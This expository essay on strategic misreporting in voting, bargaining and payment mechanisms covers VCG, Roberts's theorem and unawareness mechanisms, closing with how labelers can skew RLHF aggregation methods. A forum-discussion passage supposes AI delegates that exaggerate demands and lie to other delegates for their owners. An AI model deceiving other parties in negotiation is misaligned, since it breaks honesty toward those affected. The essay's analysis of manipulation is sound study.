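For Ana's score of the wells, the number is 0.7 × p(wells, river) − 0.3 × p(wells, dam). She should give the wells 1 if she thinks a tie between the wells and the river is more than three-sevenths as likely as a tie between the wells and the dam, and 0 if she thinks it is less likely than that. Her true score of 0.7 affects whether she reports 1 or 0, but she should not report 0.7 in either case.

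When everyone votes like this, the summed rule becomes approval voting, in which people mark each action as acceptable or not and the action accepted by the most people wins. Dhillon and Mertens had suspected this. Núñez and Laslier proved that in their model, score voting has the same equilibria as approval voting, however many points the scale has. In an equilibrium, no one can do better by changing only their own ballot. They also proved that if each voter has a fixed number of points to divide among the candidates, the rule has the same equilibria as plurality voting, because everyone gives all their points to one candidate.

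In the valley, the race is close between the dam and the wells. If Ana and Chen both cut their scores for the wells to 0, the dam wins by 2 to 1. The group loses little, since the true totals are 2.0 for the dam and 2.1 for the wells. But the ballots would look the same if Ana and Chen each valued the wells at 0.95, which would raise the wells' true total to 2.9. The group asked for scores to find compromises like this, and exaggeration hides them.

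With only three voters, a middling score can work better than an extreme one. Suppose Ana thinks the others' scores are either those in the original example, where any report below 0.6 for the wells gets her the dam, or ones that add up to 0 for the dam, 1 for the wells and 1.5 for the river. In the second case the dam can't win, and she needs to report more than 0.5 for the wells to keep the river from winning. A report of 0.55 gets her the best available result in both cases, while 0 fails in the second and 1 fails in the first. Núñez and Laslier also constructed a small election in which a voter's only best ballot includes a middling score, so a middling score in a small group doesn't prove that the voter is honest.

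### A bargain between Ana and Ben

Bargaining avoids the problem of units. John Nash's solution, from 1950, starts from a disagreement outcome, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree. If d_i is person *i*'s score for that outcome, the Nash bargaining solution is the action or lottery x that maximises the product of everyone's gains,

(V_1(x) − d_1) × (V_2(x) − d_2) × …,

among those that leave nobody worse off than disagreement. If Ana multiplies all her scores by ten, every product grows tenfold and the same x still comes out on top.

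Suppose only Ana and Ben bargain, they may agree on a lottery, and the river stays untouched if they don't agree. Ana's disagreement score is 0 and Ben's is 0.2. If the lottery picks the dam with probability q and the wells with probability 1 − q, Ana gains 0.7 + 0.3q and Ben gains 0.8 − q. The product of their gains is largest at q = 0, so if both report honestly, they agree on the wells for certain.

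If Ana reports w for the wells instead of 0.7, the product becomes (w + (1 − w)q) × (0.8 − q), and its maximum is at

q = 0.4 − w / (2(1 − w)),

or at 0 if this is negative.

| Ana's report for the wells | Probability of the dam | Ana's true expected score | Ben's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (honest) | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.275 | 0.7825 | 0.725 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.6 |

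Reporting 0.5, which won her the dam under the summed rule, gains her nothing here. The result changes only when her report drops below four-ninths, and then gradually. Even the most extreme lie about the wells gains her 0.12, compared with 0.3 under the summed rule.

When two people bargain under Nash's solution, each gets at least half of the largest gain they could have had, measured by their own report. Gómez (2003) describes this property in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* and credits Joel Sobel with seeing why it matters for lying. It limits the damage from exaggeration. Ben's largest possible gain is 0.8, from 0.2 to 1, and half of that takes him to 0.6, which is exactly where Ana's most extreme lie about the wells leaves him.

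### Lying about the disagreement outcome

Ana does better by lying about the river. If she scores the dam and the wells honestly but gives the river 0.9 instead of 0, she seems hardly to mind whether the talks fail. By her report, any lottery that gives the dam less than a two-thirds chance is worse for her than the river. The solution now gives the dam a probability of 0.733, which raises her true expected score to 0.92. Ben's expected score is 0.267, barely more than his score for the river. He is still guaranteed half his largest gain, but that gain now counts only the deals that Ana claims to prefer to the river, and few of those are any good for him.

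This lie is riskier than the one about the wells. If Ana reports more than 0.94 for the river, no lottery seems acceptable to both of them, and she gets the river, her worst outcome. The same happens if she reports 0.9 and Ben also exaggerates by reporting 0.9, because he then appears to insist on at least a 90% chance of the wells while she appears to insist on at least a two-thirds chance of the dam. The river is worth 0 to her and 0.2 to him, whereas honest reports would have given them 0.7 and 1.

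Agreeing in advance that the river is the disagreement outcome doesn't help, because its worth to each person is still private. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) also models a rule that calculates the disagreement point from declared utilities, and warns that the outcome may not even be Pareto-optimal after people manipulate them. An arbitrator could set the disagreement scores without asking, but would then need to know what the river is worth to Ben, including the part that involves his ancestors.

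### What happens when both sides lie well

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied lying by two risk-averse people who divide a single good by Nash's solution. Everyone knows that both want more of the good, so they can lie only about how much each extra bit is worth to them. The faster extra bits lose value to a person, the more risk-averse that person is, and the less Nash's solution gives them. Each person therefore does best to claim as little risk aversion as the rule permits, whatever the other claims. Both report that every bit is worth the same, and they split the good equally.

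Gómez works through a similar case with two goods. One person's utility is the square root of their share of everything, and the other's is equal to their share. If both report honestly, the first person gets a third. If the first person claims to have the second's utility function, each gets half. The second person can't gain by lying because their honest report is already at the limit of what the rule allows, so the equal split favours the first person, who could lie usefully.

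Equal division depends on the rule accepting only risk-averse reports. Gómez asked why people who are willing to lie would stop at that limit, and removed it. If Nash's solution then can't be applied to the set of outcomes the reported utilities produce, a coin toss decides who gets everything. In the example, any split that gives the first person between a quarter and a half can now be an equilibrium. Whoever can credibly commit to a report first chooses among these splits.

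When there are several goods, people can also lie about which ones they prefer. Sobel (1981) proved in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* that, for a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's, the equilibria of the lying game always include certain market outcomes. These are the allocations that would result if both people had equal incomes and traded at market prices according to their true utilities. Sobel later proved the same in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* for rules that sum utilities rescaled from 0 to 1. So if people lie skilfully enough, it may matter little whether the group sums their scores or bargains over them.

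These results are about goods that people can divide and take home. A dam is closer to a public good, which everyone gets in the same amount. Kıbrıs extended the analysis to two or more people who bargain over how much of a public good to produce and who pays for it. Here too there are some attractive equilibria, in which each person faces a personal price for the public good and everyone wants the same amount at those prices. But in one of Kıbrıs's examples, two people reach an equilibrium that isn't Pareto-optimal, so both could do better if they could trust each other's reports. The valley's problem is harder still, because the three can't build a third of a dam and so far have no money to compensate one another.

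### The delegate that asks for twelve

A person can commit to a report by building it into a machine. In 2010, contributors to an online forum discussed how an AI could represent a group whose members' utilities have no common unit. One suggested giving each member an AI delegate with that member's utility function and letting the delegates negotiate, with a random draw among them if they failed to agree.

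Another contributor objected that people would exaggerate when programming their delegates. Suppose your ideal amount of some good is 6 units. You could program your delegate to want 12, but to settle for 6 in exchange for concessions on something else you care about. You would win those concessions without giving up anything you wanted. Or suppose the others want none of the good and the delegates split the difference. An honest delegate would get you 3 units, while one that demands 12 would get you all 6.

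A third contributor doubted that owners would bother to deceive their own delegates. If delegates can't read each other's minds, one programmed with its owner's true preferences could probably lie to the others more skilfully than its owner could by deceiving it. The delegate would then exaggerate instead of the owner. Another contributor argued that reading utility functions directly from people's brains wouldn't be safe either, since people might rewrite their own preferences to gain an advantage. The person who proposed the scheme agreed that exaggeration was a standard concern in bargaining theory, and thought that AIs would have to solve it anyway to negotiate with each other.

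### How much people exaggerate in experiments

The theory assumes that people work out their best lie and tell it. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) tested this by having 120 people in Karlsruhe vote in groups of five on how to divide 100 units of money among three public projects. Each person was assigned an ideal division and earned up to 2 euros a round, with more money the closer the result came to that ideal. Half the groups used the average of the five proposals, and the other half used the median proposal for each project, scaled up or down to fit the budget. Group members voted for several rounds without knowing each other's ideals, then for several rounds knowing them.

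People can gain by exaggerating when proposals are averaged, for the same reason they can when scores are summed. In one set-up, honest proposals would have averaged 23, 22.6 and 54.4 across the three projects. If everyone puts all the money on the project they most want to fund, the average is 20, 20 and 60, and no one can get a result they prefer by changing only their own proposal. The exaggerations largely cancel out, at least when everyone exaggerates.

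In 288 rounds under the averaging rule, the result never matched what honest proposals would have produced. Under the median rule, it matched in 13.5% of rounds, and in 24% of those where people knew each other's ideals. This comparison overstates the difference in honesty, because one false proposal usually shifts an average, while several may leave a median unchanged. But individual votes were also honest more often under the median rule. Under averaging, people mostly went to the extremes when it was easy to see which extreme would help them. The scaled median can also reward a false proposal, but one that is hard to find. In the set-up above, someone whose ideal is 20, 20 and 60 should propose 35, 35 and 30, but nobody in that position managed to exploit this.

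Other evidence suggests that people exaggerate less when the best lie is hard to work out. In *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, Kube and Puppe (2009) ran laboratory elections under the Borda count. Voters manipulated surprisingly little, even when they knew the others' preferences, but significantly more when they also knew how the others had voted. Ana can guess her neighbours' scores fairly well, so she is closer than most voters to knowing how the others voted.

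Evidence from a real electorate is harder to interpret, because the voters studied had nothing to gain by exaggerating. *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment at five polling stations during the first round of the 2012 French presidential election. Of the 4,319 voters invited to grade the ten candidates as well as vote, 2,340 did so, on ballots that did not count towards the result. Each used approval voting and one longer scale (−1 to 1, 0 to 2 or 0 to 20). Baujard and colleagues note that strategic behaviour might not be a central issue when voters grade candidates in political elections.

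The experiment showed that honest scores depend more on the choice of scale than rescaling assumes. Voters scored differently on a scale from −1 to 1 than on one from 0 to 2, although both have three grades, because a negative grade seems to carry its own meaning. The effect also varied between candidates, so a group can't correct for it by adding a constant to every score.

People may also exaggerate out of habit. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, had pairs of people bargain by naming their terms at the same time, and added a bonus for reaching a settlement. People kept shading their bids even when the bonus was large enough that revealing their true value was their best choice, whatever the other side did.

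## Payments that make honesty pay, and why they need a common currency

People can gain by exaggerating under the summed rule because exaggeration carries no penalty. If the valley has money, the group can charge for it, but it has to find a charge that never makes anyone regret reporting honestly.

Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* starts with the sale of a single item to whoever values it most. If the winner pays nothing, everyone names an enormous value. If the winner pays their own bid, everyone bids less than the item is worth to them, by an amount that depends on what they guess others will bid. William Vickrey's 1961 solution is to charge the winner the second-highest bid. A person's bid then decides only whether they win, not what they pay. Bidding more than the item is worth to them only risks overpaying, and bidding less only risks losing it at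 a price they would gladly have paid.

Edward Clarke (1971) and Theodore Groves (1973) extended the idea to any choice among actions, and economists call the result the VCG mechanism, after all three. It assumes that preferences are quasilinear. If the group takes action *a* and person *i* pays z units of money, then *i*'s utility is

v_i(a) − z,

where v_i(a) is what the action is worth to *i* in money. Each extra unit costs *i* the same, whatever the action and however much *i* has already paid. Nisan notes that money does two jobs here. It measures how much someone prefers one action to another, and people can hand it over.

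### Making Ana want what the group wants

The mechanism is easiest to derive from a scheme that no group could afford. The group chooses the action with the highest total reported value, then pays each person the sum of everyone else's reported values for that action. Suppose one score point is worth one unit of money to everyone in the valley. If everyone reports honestly, the group chooses the wells and pays Ana 1.4, Ben 1.1 and Chen 1.7. Ana gets 0.7 from the wells and 1.4 in money, so she ends up with 2.1, the group's total value for the wells. Whichever action the group chooses, she receives her own true value for it plus the values the others reported. She therefore wants the group to choose the action for which this sum is highest, and reporting honestly ensures that it does.

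This costs 4.2 units to make a choice worth 2.1. The group can get the money back by charging each person an amount that they can't influence. Ana's charge then has no bearing on which report is best for her. Clarke's version charges her the highest total that the others could have had if she had not taken part. Putting the two sums together, person *i* pays

z_i = max_b Σ_{j≠i} r_j(b) − Σ_{j≠i} r_j(a*),

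where r_j is what person *j* reports and a* is the chosen action. The University of Bonn's lecture notes *Algorithmic Game Theory* describe this as the loss that a person's presence causes the others, or the person's externality. It is never negative, so the group never has to pay anyone.

The proof that honesty is optimal takes one line of algebra. If the group chooses action *a*, person *i*'s utility after payment is

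v_i(a) + Σ_{j≠i} r_j(a) − max_b Σ_{j≠i} r_j(b).

*i*'s report cannot change the last term. If *i* reports v_i, the rule picks the action that maximizes the sum of the first two terms, so no other report can give *i* a better result. This holds whether or not the others are honest, so the mechanism is strategyproof.

### What Ana's lie costs

Another way to see this is as a menu with prices. Ben's and Chen's reports fix what Ana would have to pay for each action, and her own report only selects one. With honest reports, the prices are:

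| | Dam | Wells | Untouched river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana would pay | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Ben would pay | 0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Chen would pay | 0.7 | 0 | 1.5 |

After payments, each of the three people does best with the wells. Ana and Chen pay nothing, because the wells would still have won if either one had been absent. Without Ben, the dam would have won, and it would have been worth 2.0 to Ana and Chen together. The wells are worth only 1.1 to them, so Ben pays the difference of 0.9. This leaves him with 0.1, which is still more than he would get from the dam for free.

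If Ana now reports 0.5 for the wells, the dam wins. She gains 0.3 in value and pays 0.4, so the lie leaves her 0.1 worse off. A bigger lie costs the same, because the price of the dam depends only on what Ben and Chen report.

Strategyproofness protects the group only against people who lie separately, and two people who lie together can both gain. If Ana and Chen both report 0 for the wells, the dam wins by 2 to 1 and neither pays anything, because each one's false report removes the payment the other would have owed. Ana gains 0.3 and Chen 0.6, though either of them would have lost 0.1 by lying alone.

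### The money has to leave the valley

Somebody has to receive Ben's payment of 0.9. If Ana and Chen split it, each gets 0.45. Ana can then report 0.61 for the wells instead of 0.7. The wells still win, but the loss that Ben appears to cause rises to 0.99, so Ana's half rises to 0.495. She again has a reason to lie, now about an action she is content to see win.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1979 that, under quasilinear preferences, a strategyproof rule that always picks the action with the highest total value can't always make the payments add up to zero. In *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*, Nath and Sandholm (2016) considered strategyproof rules whose payments do always add up to zero, and which use no chance and don't favour any action by name. They showed that any such rule must make at least one person a "sink", whose values don't affect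 which action is chosen and who collects what the others pay.

In the valley, the outcome depends on who is the sink. If Chen is the sink, the wells win by 1.7 to 1 on Ana's and Ben's reports, and Ben pays Chen 0.3. If Ben is the sink, the dam wins and nobody pays anything, so Ben gets neither the wells nor any money. Larger groups have less to lose by ignoring one person. Nath and Sandholm proved that the worst possible loss per person, as a share of the range of possible values, shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n people. Drawing the sink by lot halves the worst-case loss when there are only two actions. On real data from two applications, the loss under a simple randomized rule was 5 to 100 times smaller than the worst case.

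The budget can also balance if the group accepts a weaker kind of honesty, in which telling the truth is best on average, given what people expect of one another. This requires everyone to know and agree on how likely the others are to hold various values. People who disagree about what exists are unlikely to meet this requirement.

In 1991 the computer scientists Ephrati and Rosenschein proposed Clarke's payments as a way for automated agents to reach agreement without negotiating. In their example, three agents want different arrangements of coloured blocks and vote on which of six arrangements to build first. One scoring method they suggest takes the value of an agent's goal and subtracts the number of moves still needed to reach it from a given arrangement. One agent needs four moves to reach its goal from the starting position, so the goal is valued at 4. It would need five moves from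 the first of the six arrangements, so that arrangement scores −1. Every agent's scores are counted in moves, so they already share a common unit.

They found the same problem with refunds. When the agents report honestly, the winning arrangement is worth 1 to the first agent and nobody pays. By misreporting, that agent can make an arrangement win that is worth 0 to it, and cause the other two to pay 2 each. If those 4 units were refunded equally, the first agent's share would more than make up for its loss. To remedy this, they divided the society into separate voting groups, so that anyone who owed money could pay it to an agent in a different group.

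Ephrati and Rosenschein also suggested that agents could pay by working towards other agents' goals later, which might remove the need for an explicit currency, though someone would have to record the debts. They asked whether an agent could avoid paying by continually joining new voting groups. They also warned against dividing the work of carrying out the decision according to how much each agent said it wanted the result. If the valley makes Ben dig because he gave the wells a 1, he has a reason to give them a lower score, so the group has to settle who digs before anyone reports.

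### Payments can support only one family of rules

The valley might want to use payments with a different rule. For example, it could choose the action whose worst-off person does best, which would also be the wells here, since even Chen gives them 0.4. A theorem that Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 rules this out. As Dobzinski and Nisan, in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*, summarise it, if people's values can be any numbers and at least three actions can win, then the only rules that payments can make strategyproof are weighted versions of VCG. These choose the action with the highest value of

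Σ_i k_i · v_i(a) + C_a.

Each k_i is a fixed weight of zero or more for one person, and each C_a is a fixed bonus or handicap for one action. The group might give Ben a weight of 2 because he lives beside the river, or give the dam a handicap because nobody can undo it. A dictatorship is the special case in which only one person has a positive weight. Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan gave shorter proofs of the result in *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem*.

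Marchant and Mishra point out in *The characterization of affine maximizers when there are only two alternatives* that the theorem doesn't hold for two actions. For instance, a majority vote between two actions is strategyproof, but it ignores how strongly people prefer one action to the other.

With three or more actions, Roberts's theorem is much less restrictive than the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because everyone's values can count. But the weights and bonuses have to stay the same whatever people report, which is a problem whenever money isn't worth the same to everyone.

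### When points are not money

If the valley has no money, or nobody will accept money for a decision about graves, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again unless the group can find a substitute for money. Even where money exists, a group can easily make the mistake of treating scores as sums of money, though nothing makes one point worth one unit of money.

Suppose a unit of money is worth only half a point to Ana. She again reports 0.5 for the wells, gets the dam and pays 0.4 units. That money is now worth only 0.2 points to her, while the dam gives her 0.3 points more than the wells, so she gains 0.1 points by lying. The proof still holds when people report their values in money, but here the group asked for values in points and charged in money.

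The group can correct this by asking everyone for values in money. Ana's honest values are then 2 for the dam, 1.4 for the wells and 0 for the river. If a unit is still worth one point to Ben and Chen, the dam wins by 3.0 to 2.8. Ana pays 0.4 units, which leaves her with 0.8 points, and she could not do better by lying. But her earlier lie would have led to the same result and the same payment. Her opinion now counts for twice as much as before because a unit is worth half as much to her as to the others. A rule that adds up money values favours people who care least about money, and they will often be rich.

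Giving Ana a weight of one half would make the group choose the wells again. She would still have no reason to misreport, because the weighted version of VCG would also double her price for the dam. But the group would have to know in advance what money is worth to her, and if it asked her, she would gain by claiming to be poorer than she is.

In these cases a unit of money is worth the same to Ana however much she pays and whatever the group does. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (Ma, Meir and Parkes, 2018) examines how far preferences can depart from this before honesty stops being the best strategy. If person *i*'s utility is v_i(a) − α_i · z, where α_i is a constant for each person, VCG still works on values expressed in money. It also works when money becomes more or less valuable to someone, as long as the extra amount they would pay for one action over another doesn't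 depend on the prices. The paper calls such preferences parallel.

Ordinary changes in wealth don't usually meet that condition. Suppose Ana loses half a point per unit on the first 0.4 units she pays, and two points per unit after that. She would pay up to 0.45 units to have the dam instead of the wells if the wells are free, but only 0.15 more for the dam if the wells cost 0.65. So no single payment measures how much more the dam is worth to her.

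The group could ask her for the most she would pay for each action instead of getting the river for free. Her honest answers are 0.8 for the dam and 0.65 for the wells. With the others' values as before, the wells win by 2.05 to 1.8, and she ends up with 0.7 points. If the dam won, she would pay only 0.4 units, or 0.2 points, and end up with 0.8 points, so she does better by exaggerating how much she would pay for the dam. A shortage of money also causes trouble. If Ben has only half a unit, he can't pay 0.9 for the wells, however strongly he feels.

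### When the action changes what money is worth

World models can differ on what money will be worth. Ben might believe that once the dam goes up, the ancestors will abandon the valley and money will buy nothing. In his view, no sum could then compensate him for the dam, and he would give up nothing of value by promising to pay if the group builds it.

With Ben's actual scores, this belief gives him no reason to misreport. The dam is his worst action, and Clarke's payments always leave at least one action free. He likes that action at least as much as the dam, so the dam's price never matters to him.

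Suppose instead that he scores the wells at 1, the dam at 0.5 and the river at 0. If the others' reports make the dam free and the wells cost 0.3, he wants the wells, and he gets them by honestly reporting 0.5 for the dam. But if their reports make the river free, the wells cost 0.8 and the dam cost 0.6, he wants the dam. He expects the money he pays for the dam to be worthless, so the dam leaves him with 0.5, while the wells would leave him with 0.2. To get the dam he has to report more than 0.8 for it, but that report would lose him the wells in the first case. No single report is best in both cases, so he has to guess what the others will report.

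Ben's belief is extreme, but Ma and colleagues proved that a tiny effect of this kind is enough. In their theorem, paying a unit of money lowers each person's score by either α or β points, depending on which action the group takes. Any combination is possible, so Ana might lose α points per unit if the group builds the dam and β if it digs wells. If three or more actions can win, every strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance is a fixed-price dictatorship, in which one person chooses among the actions at prices set in advance and the others' reports don't matter, except perhaps to break ties. This is true even if α and β are almost equal and the group knows both numbers.

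They also proved a version for rules that, like Clarke's, never pay anyone and never leave an honest person worse off than getting their worst action for free. The result is again a fixed-price dictatorship if everyone except one person might have at least one kind of non-parallel preference, as well as any quasilinear one. If the valley could be sure that Ana's and Chen's preferences were parallel, it could run VCG on their reports alone. That wouldn't be a dictatorship, but it would leave out Ben, whose unusual beliefs were the reason for worrying about money.

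Restricting the choice to two actions also helps here, because everyone who prefers paying less to paying more then counts as having parallel preferences. The group can therefore ask how much each person would pay to get their preferred action rather than accept the other one for free.

People may also fail to recognise the same thing as money. Suppose Ana counts in coins, while Ben cares only about merit with the ancestors. Each may be able to say exactly what the wells are worth in their own terms. But the group can't add coins to merit, and it can't charge or pay Ben in merit, because in Ana's view there is nothing to transfer. If a neighbouring village would take coins in exchange for prayers that Ben accepts as genuine, the two currencies would have an exchange rate and the problem would mostly go away. The two Google investors who traded without sharing a vocabulary didn't need such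 an exchange, presumably because both wanted dollars.

### When a bidder has never heard of something

The payments described so far reward people for reporting their values honestly, but they give nobody a reason to tell the others about something relevant that the others haven't thought of. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) studies groups in which some people lack concepts that others have, a condition called unawareness. This differs from uncertainty, because a builder who is uncertain whether an unexploded bomb lies under the site can ask about it, while one who has never thought of bombs doesn't know there is anything to ask. Telling the second builder that digging near a railway station may or may not turn up a wartime bomb conveys no information in the strict sense, since the statement is true whatever happens, but it can still change the builder's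 estimate of the cost.

Their main example is an auction with two bidders. The item is worth 2 to bidder 1. Bidder 2 thinks it is worth 1, but would value it at 3 if she knew of some feature that only bidder 1 has thought of. In a second-price auction, both bid what they think the item is worth. Bidder 1 wins, pays 1 and gains 1, although the item would be worth more to bidder 2. Bidder 1 keeps quiet about the feature because if he mentioned it, bidder 2 would bid 3 and win, and he would gain nothing.

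A second-price auction is a simple case of VCG, and nobody in this one has made a false report. But a bid is just a number and passes on no concepts. The valley's private action scores have the same drawback. Critics of reverse auctions, in which sellers bid to do a job, similarly say that these auctions stop buyers from drawing on what the sellers know. Pram and Schipper cite a proposal by the US Department of Defense and two other federal agencies to ban reverse auctions for complex design and construction work.

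Pram and Schipper's remedy is to let people report more than once, in more detail than a single number. Each person first describes their values or costs using the concepts they have. A mediator collects every concept mentioned and sends the full list to everyone. Each person must then restate their report to cover the whole list while staying consistent with what they said before. When nobody has anything to add, the group chooses the action with the highest total value and calculates VCG payments from the final reports.

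*Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025), a shorter version of the paper, gives an example of two contractors quoting for a job with three cost items. One contractor knows only of items *a* and *b*, and quotes 23 + 41 = 64. The other knows only of *b* and *c*, and quotes 38 + 29 = 67. After the mediator announces all three items, the first contractor adds 16 for *c* and the second adds 19 for *a*, which raises their totals to 80 and 86. Neither may change their earlier figures. The buyer didn't need to know about all three items in advance either. She can promise to choose whatever turns out to have the highest total value, even though she can't promise a particular outcome for situations she has never thought of, and a court could check afterwards that she kept her promise.

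### Paying people to speak up

Repeated reporting alone doesn't give bidder 1 a reason to mention the feature, so Pram and Schipper add a reward. If exactly one person is the first to submit a report that covers every concept on the final list, that person receives a sum equal to the most they could have lost by revealing what they know. The others share the cost equally, so the reward doesn't change the group's deficit or surplus.

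In the auction, bidder 1 could lose at most 1 by speaking up. Bidder 2 wins the item after she hears about the feature. Under Pram and Schipper's formula, she pays the second-highest bid of 2, plus 1 to bidder 1. Bidder 1 gains 1, the same as if he had kept quiet, so he no longer has a reason to hide the feature. The item goes to the bidder who values it most, but she pays the full 3 that it is worth to her and gains nothing.

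Pram and Schipper proved that under this mechanism, reporting everything honestly is best for each person at every stage, given what that person can conceive of happening next. If everyone reports honestly, the process takes at most three rounds, and the last only confirms that nobody has more to add. With Clarke's payments, the mechanism never runs a deficit, even when unforeseen problems arise.

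However, people may regret joining. In another of their examples, bidder 1 thinks an item is worth 1 to her and expects to lose the auction and pay nothing. Bidder 2 then reveals something that raises the item's value to 2 for her and lowers it to 1 for him. She wins, pays 1 for the item and owes him another 2 for the revelation, so she ends up 1 worse off than if she hadn't taken part. Someone who suspects that the others know things she doesn't may refuse to join, even if she has no idea what they know. When a buyer invites sellers to bid for a job, Pram and Schipper avoid this problem by having the buyer pay all the rewards.

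### Hiding a concept is easier to prevent than faking one

Bidder 1's information affects what the item is worth to bidder 2. This dependence usually makes honest mechanisms impossible, as in Feng and Wu's auctions. Pram and Schipper avoid this problem because, in their model, people can misreport their awareness in only one direction. Bidder 1 can pretend not to have thought of the feature, but bidder 2 can't pretend to have thought of it, since she would need the concept to describe it. The fullest report anyone can make is therefore the honest one, so a large enough reward for full reports is enough to make people report honestly. Hard evidence works the same way, since people can withhold a document they have but can't produce one that doesn't exist.

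People can invent concepts, though. Ben could announce a river spirit he doesn't believe in and say that only the wells would satisfy it. Pram and Schipper's model doesn't allow for this, because it gives each person some concepts from a fixed collection of genuine ones. They do consider people who raise genuine but irrelevant concepts to collect the reward, and their solution is to leave a concept out of the payment calculation if knowing of it wouldn't change what the group does. An invented spirit would count as relevant if Ben's reported values depended on it. Rewards for new concepts would then encourage him to invent some, unless somebody could tell the invented ones from the genuine ones.

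### Concepts that pool and ontologies that don't

The mechanism would suit some disagreements in the valley well. Suppose only Ben knows that deep wells can bring up arsenic. He wants the wells, so he has a reason to keep quiet, and the others can't ask about a danger they have never heard of. The reward would make it in his interest to tell them. Ana and Chen would then restate their values with arsenic in mind. The model assumes that people know at once how a new concept affects their values, but Ana and Chen might need a chemist to work this out. Pram and Schipper acknowledge this shortcoming.

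The model can also accommodate a concept that some people reject. Once Ben has explained the ancestors' goodwill, Ana can add it to her report with a value of zero, because the mechanism doesn't require them to agree on how much it matters. She may still object to paying her share of a reward for it. They would disagree about whether the group should have ignored the concept as irrelevant, because Ben thinks it decides everything and Ana thinks it refers to nothing.

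Rival ontologies cause more serious trouble when they can't be merged into one longer list. Pram and Schipper assume that any two levels of awareness have a combined level that contains both, and that a fuller description only adds to a poorer one. A person can "miss something" but can't perceive the "wrong" type, so people's beliefs about their own values may be incomplete but are still correct. The cost tables satisfy this, because learning about item *c* doesn't change the price of item *a*.

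But suppose Chen's drilling records convince Ana that there is no single aquifer under the valley, only separate pockets of water. Her earlier entry, which gave a 0.7 chance that "the aquifer" was sound, was then mistaken rather than incomplete, and she needs to withdraw it. The mechanism lets her add detail but not take anything back, and Pram and Schipper's proof relies on people being unable to return to a poorer description. Ben might go further and hold that what Ana calls groundwater is the ancestors themselves. A list with both "groundwater" and "ancestors" on it would count the same thing twice in his world model and include something that doesn't exist in hers, so neither would accept it as a fuller version of their own list.

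The mechanism also has all of VCG's requirements for money. Ben has to value the reward for mentioning arsenic, and value it equally whichever action the group then takes. If he thinks the dam would make money worthless, and his news about arsenic makes the group more likely to choose the dam, the payment meant to make him speak may be worth nothing to him by the time he gets it.

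## Rules that reward honesty without money, and what they cost

Without a currency that everyone values, the valley can't charge people for the losses they cause each other. It can still choose a rule under which no one gains by lying, but that rule will sometimes pick an action the group likes less than an alternative.

In 2025 an AI researcher argued that any coalition of agents should adopt a rule of this kind, one that each member does best by following honestly. The researcher objected to the standard view that agents who merge into one should maximise a weighted average of their utilities. Suppose two people are sharing a cake and value every slice equally. Maximising a weighted average gives the whole cake to whoever has the larger weight. With equal weights every division scores the same, so a tiny bribe could decide who gets the whole cake. They could toss a coin, but the loser would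 have a strong reason to break the agreement. Members can also usually learn each other's utilities only by asking, which encourages lying.

The researcher listed several rules that reward honesty without money. Each member could control one type of decision, or the group could draw a member by lot for each decision. Members could vote between two options, or one of them could choose which other member decides. The group could also use different procedures for different types of decision. The best-known example is dividing a cake by letting one person cut and the other choose.

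Some of these rules are easier to exploit than they look. In cut-and-choose, if the cutter knows that the chooser only wants the cherry, she can put it on a sliver and keep the rest of the cake. An equal cut guarantees her half, but it isn't her best move, so the rule isn't strategyproof. Delegation can also be exploited. If Ana can hand the decision to Ben or Chen after hearing what each would do, either might name an action she likes in order to be picked. Giving each member one type of decision works only if the decisions are unrelated. If Ana picks the water source while Ben decides where to lay the pipes, his best choice depends on hers. The lottery and the two-option vote are strategyproof, and Gibbard's theorems allow few other rules when people can have any preferences.

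### A parliament that draws one ballot

For questions of value, the researcher favoured a procedure that Newberry and Ord proposed for moral decisions. Members of an imagined parliament vote for their favourite options, and a randomly drawn ballot decides the outcome. This is a random dictatorship, so nobody gains by voting for anything but their favourite.

Random dictatorships ignore compromises, but members of a parliament can make deals. Suppose a neighbour likes the river best and the dam least and, like Ana, scores the wells at 0.7. A random draw between the river and the dam is worth 0.5 to each of them, but if they agree to vote for the wells, each gets 0.7. Repeated deals like this could build large coalitions.

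Deals also give people a reason to lie again. Suppose the neighbour claims that their favourite is selling the valley to a mining company, which Ana scores at −1.5. If she believes this, she expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = −0.25 without a deal. The neighbour then offers to vote for the river if she will too. That is worth 0 to her, which is better than −0.25, so she accepts, and the neighbour gets their real favourite for certain. The researcher acknowledged that once members can bargain, they benefit from opening with an extreme position and collecting concessions for giving it up. The AI delegate that asked for twelve units to get six used the same tactic.

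### One labeler can spoil a trained model

Developers who train AI systems on human feedback also have to combine people's preferences, usually without paying them for honesty. Kleine Buening and colleagues examined two methods that estimate each labeler's reward function separately and then combine the estimates. Assuming that a reward is a weighted sum of known features of the model's output, they found that labelers can gain by lying under both methods.

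MaxMin-RLHF tries to make the worst-off labeler as well off as possible. In one example, output *a* is worth 1/2 to both labelers, while output *b* is worth 3/4 to the first and 3/8 to the second. The method picks *a* if both are honest. But the first labeler can pretend to dislike a feature that only *a* has. This makes *a* appear to be worth 0 to that labeler, so the method picks *b*.

The other method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, maximises a cautious estimate of the total reward, and a single liar can ruin its result. Suppose one labeler values only a certain slogan, all the others value only accuracy, and nobody cares about formatting. The model can give an accurate answer, or a heavily formatted one with a faint trace of the slogan. The lone labeler claims to care enormously about formatting and gets the second answer. It is nearly worthless to everyone, but the liar prefers it to the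 accurate answer, which is worth nothing to them. The example relies on the other labelers' preferences being so weak that, added together, they are no stronger than the strongest claim one labeler can make.

### At worst, one part in *k*

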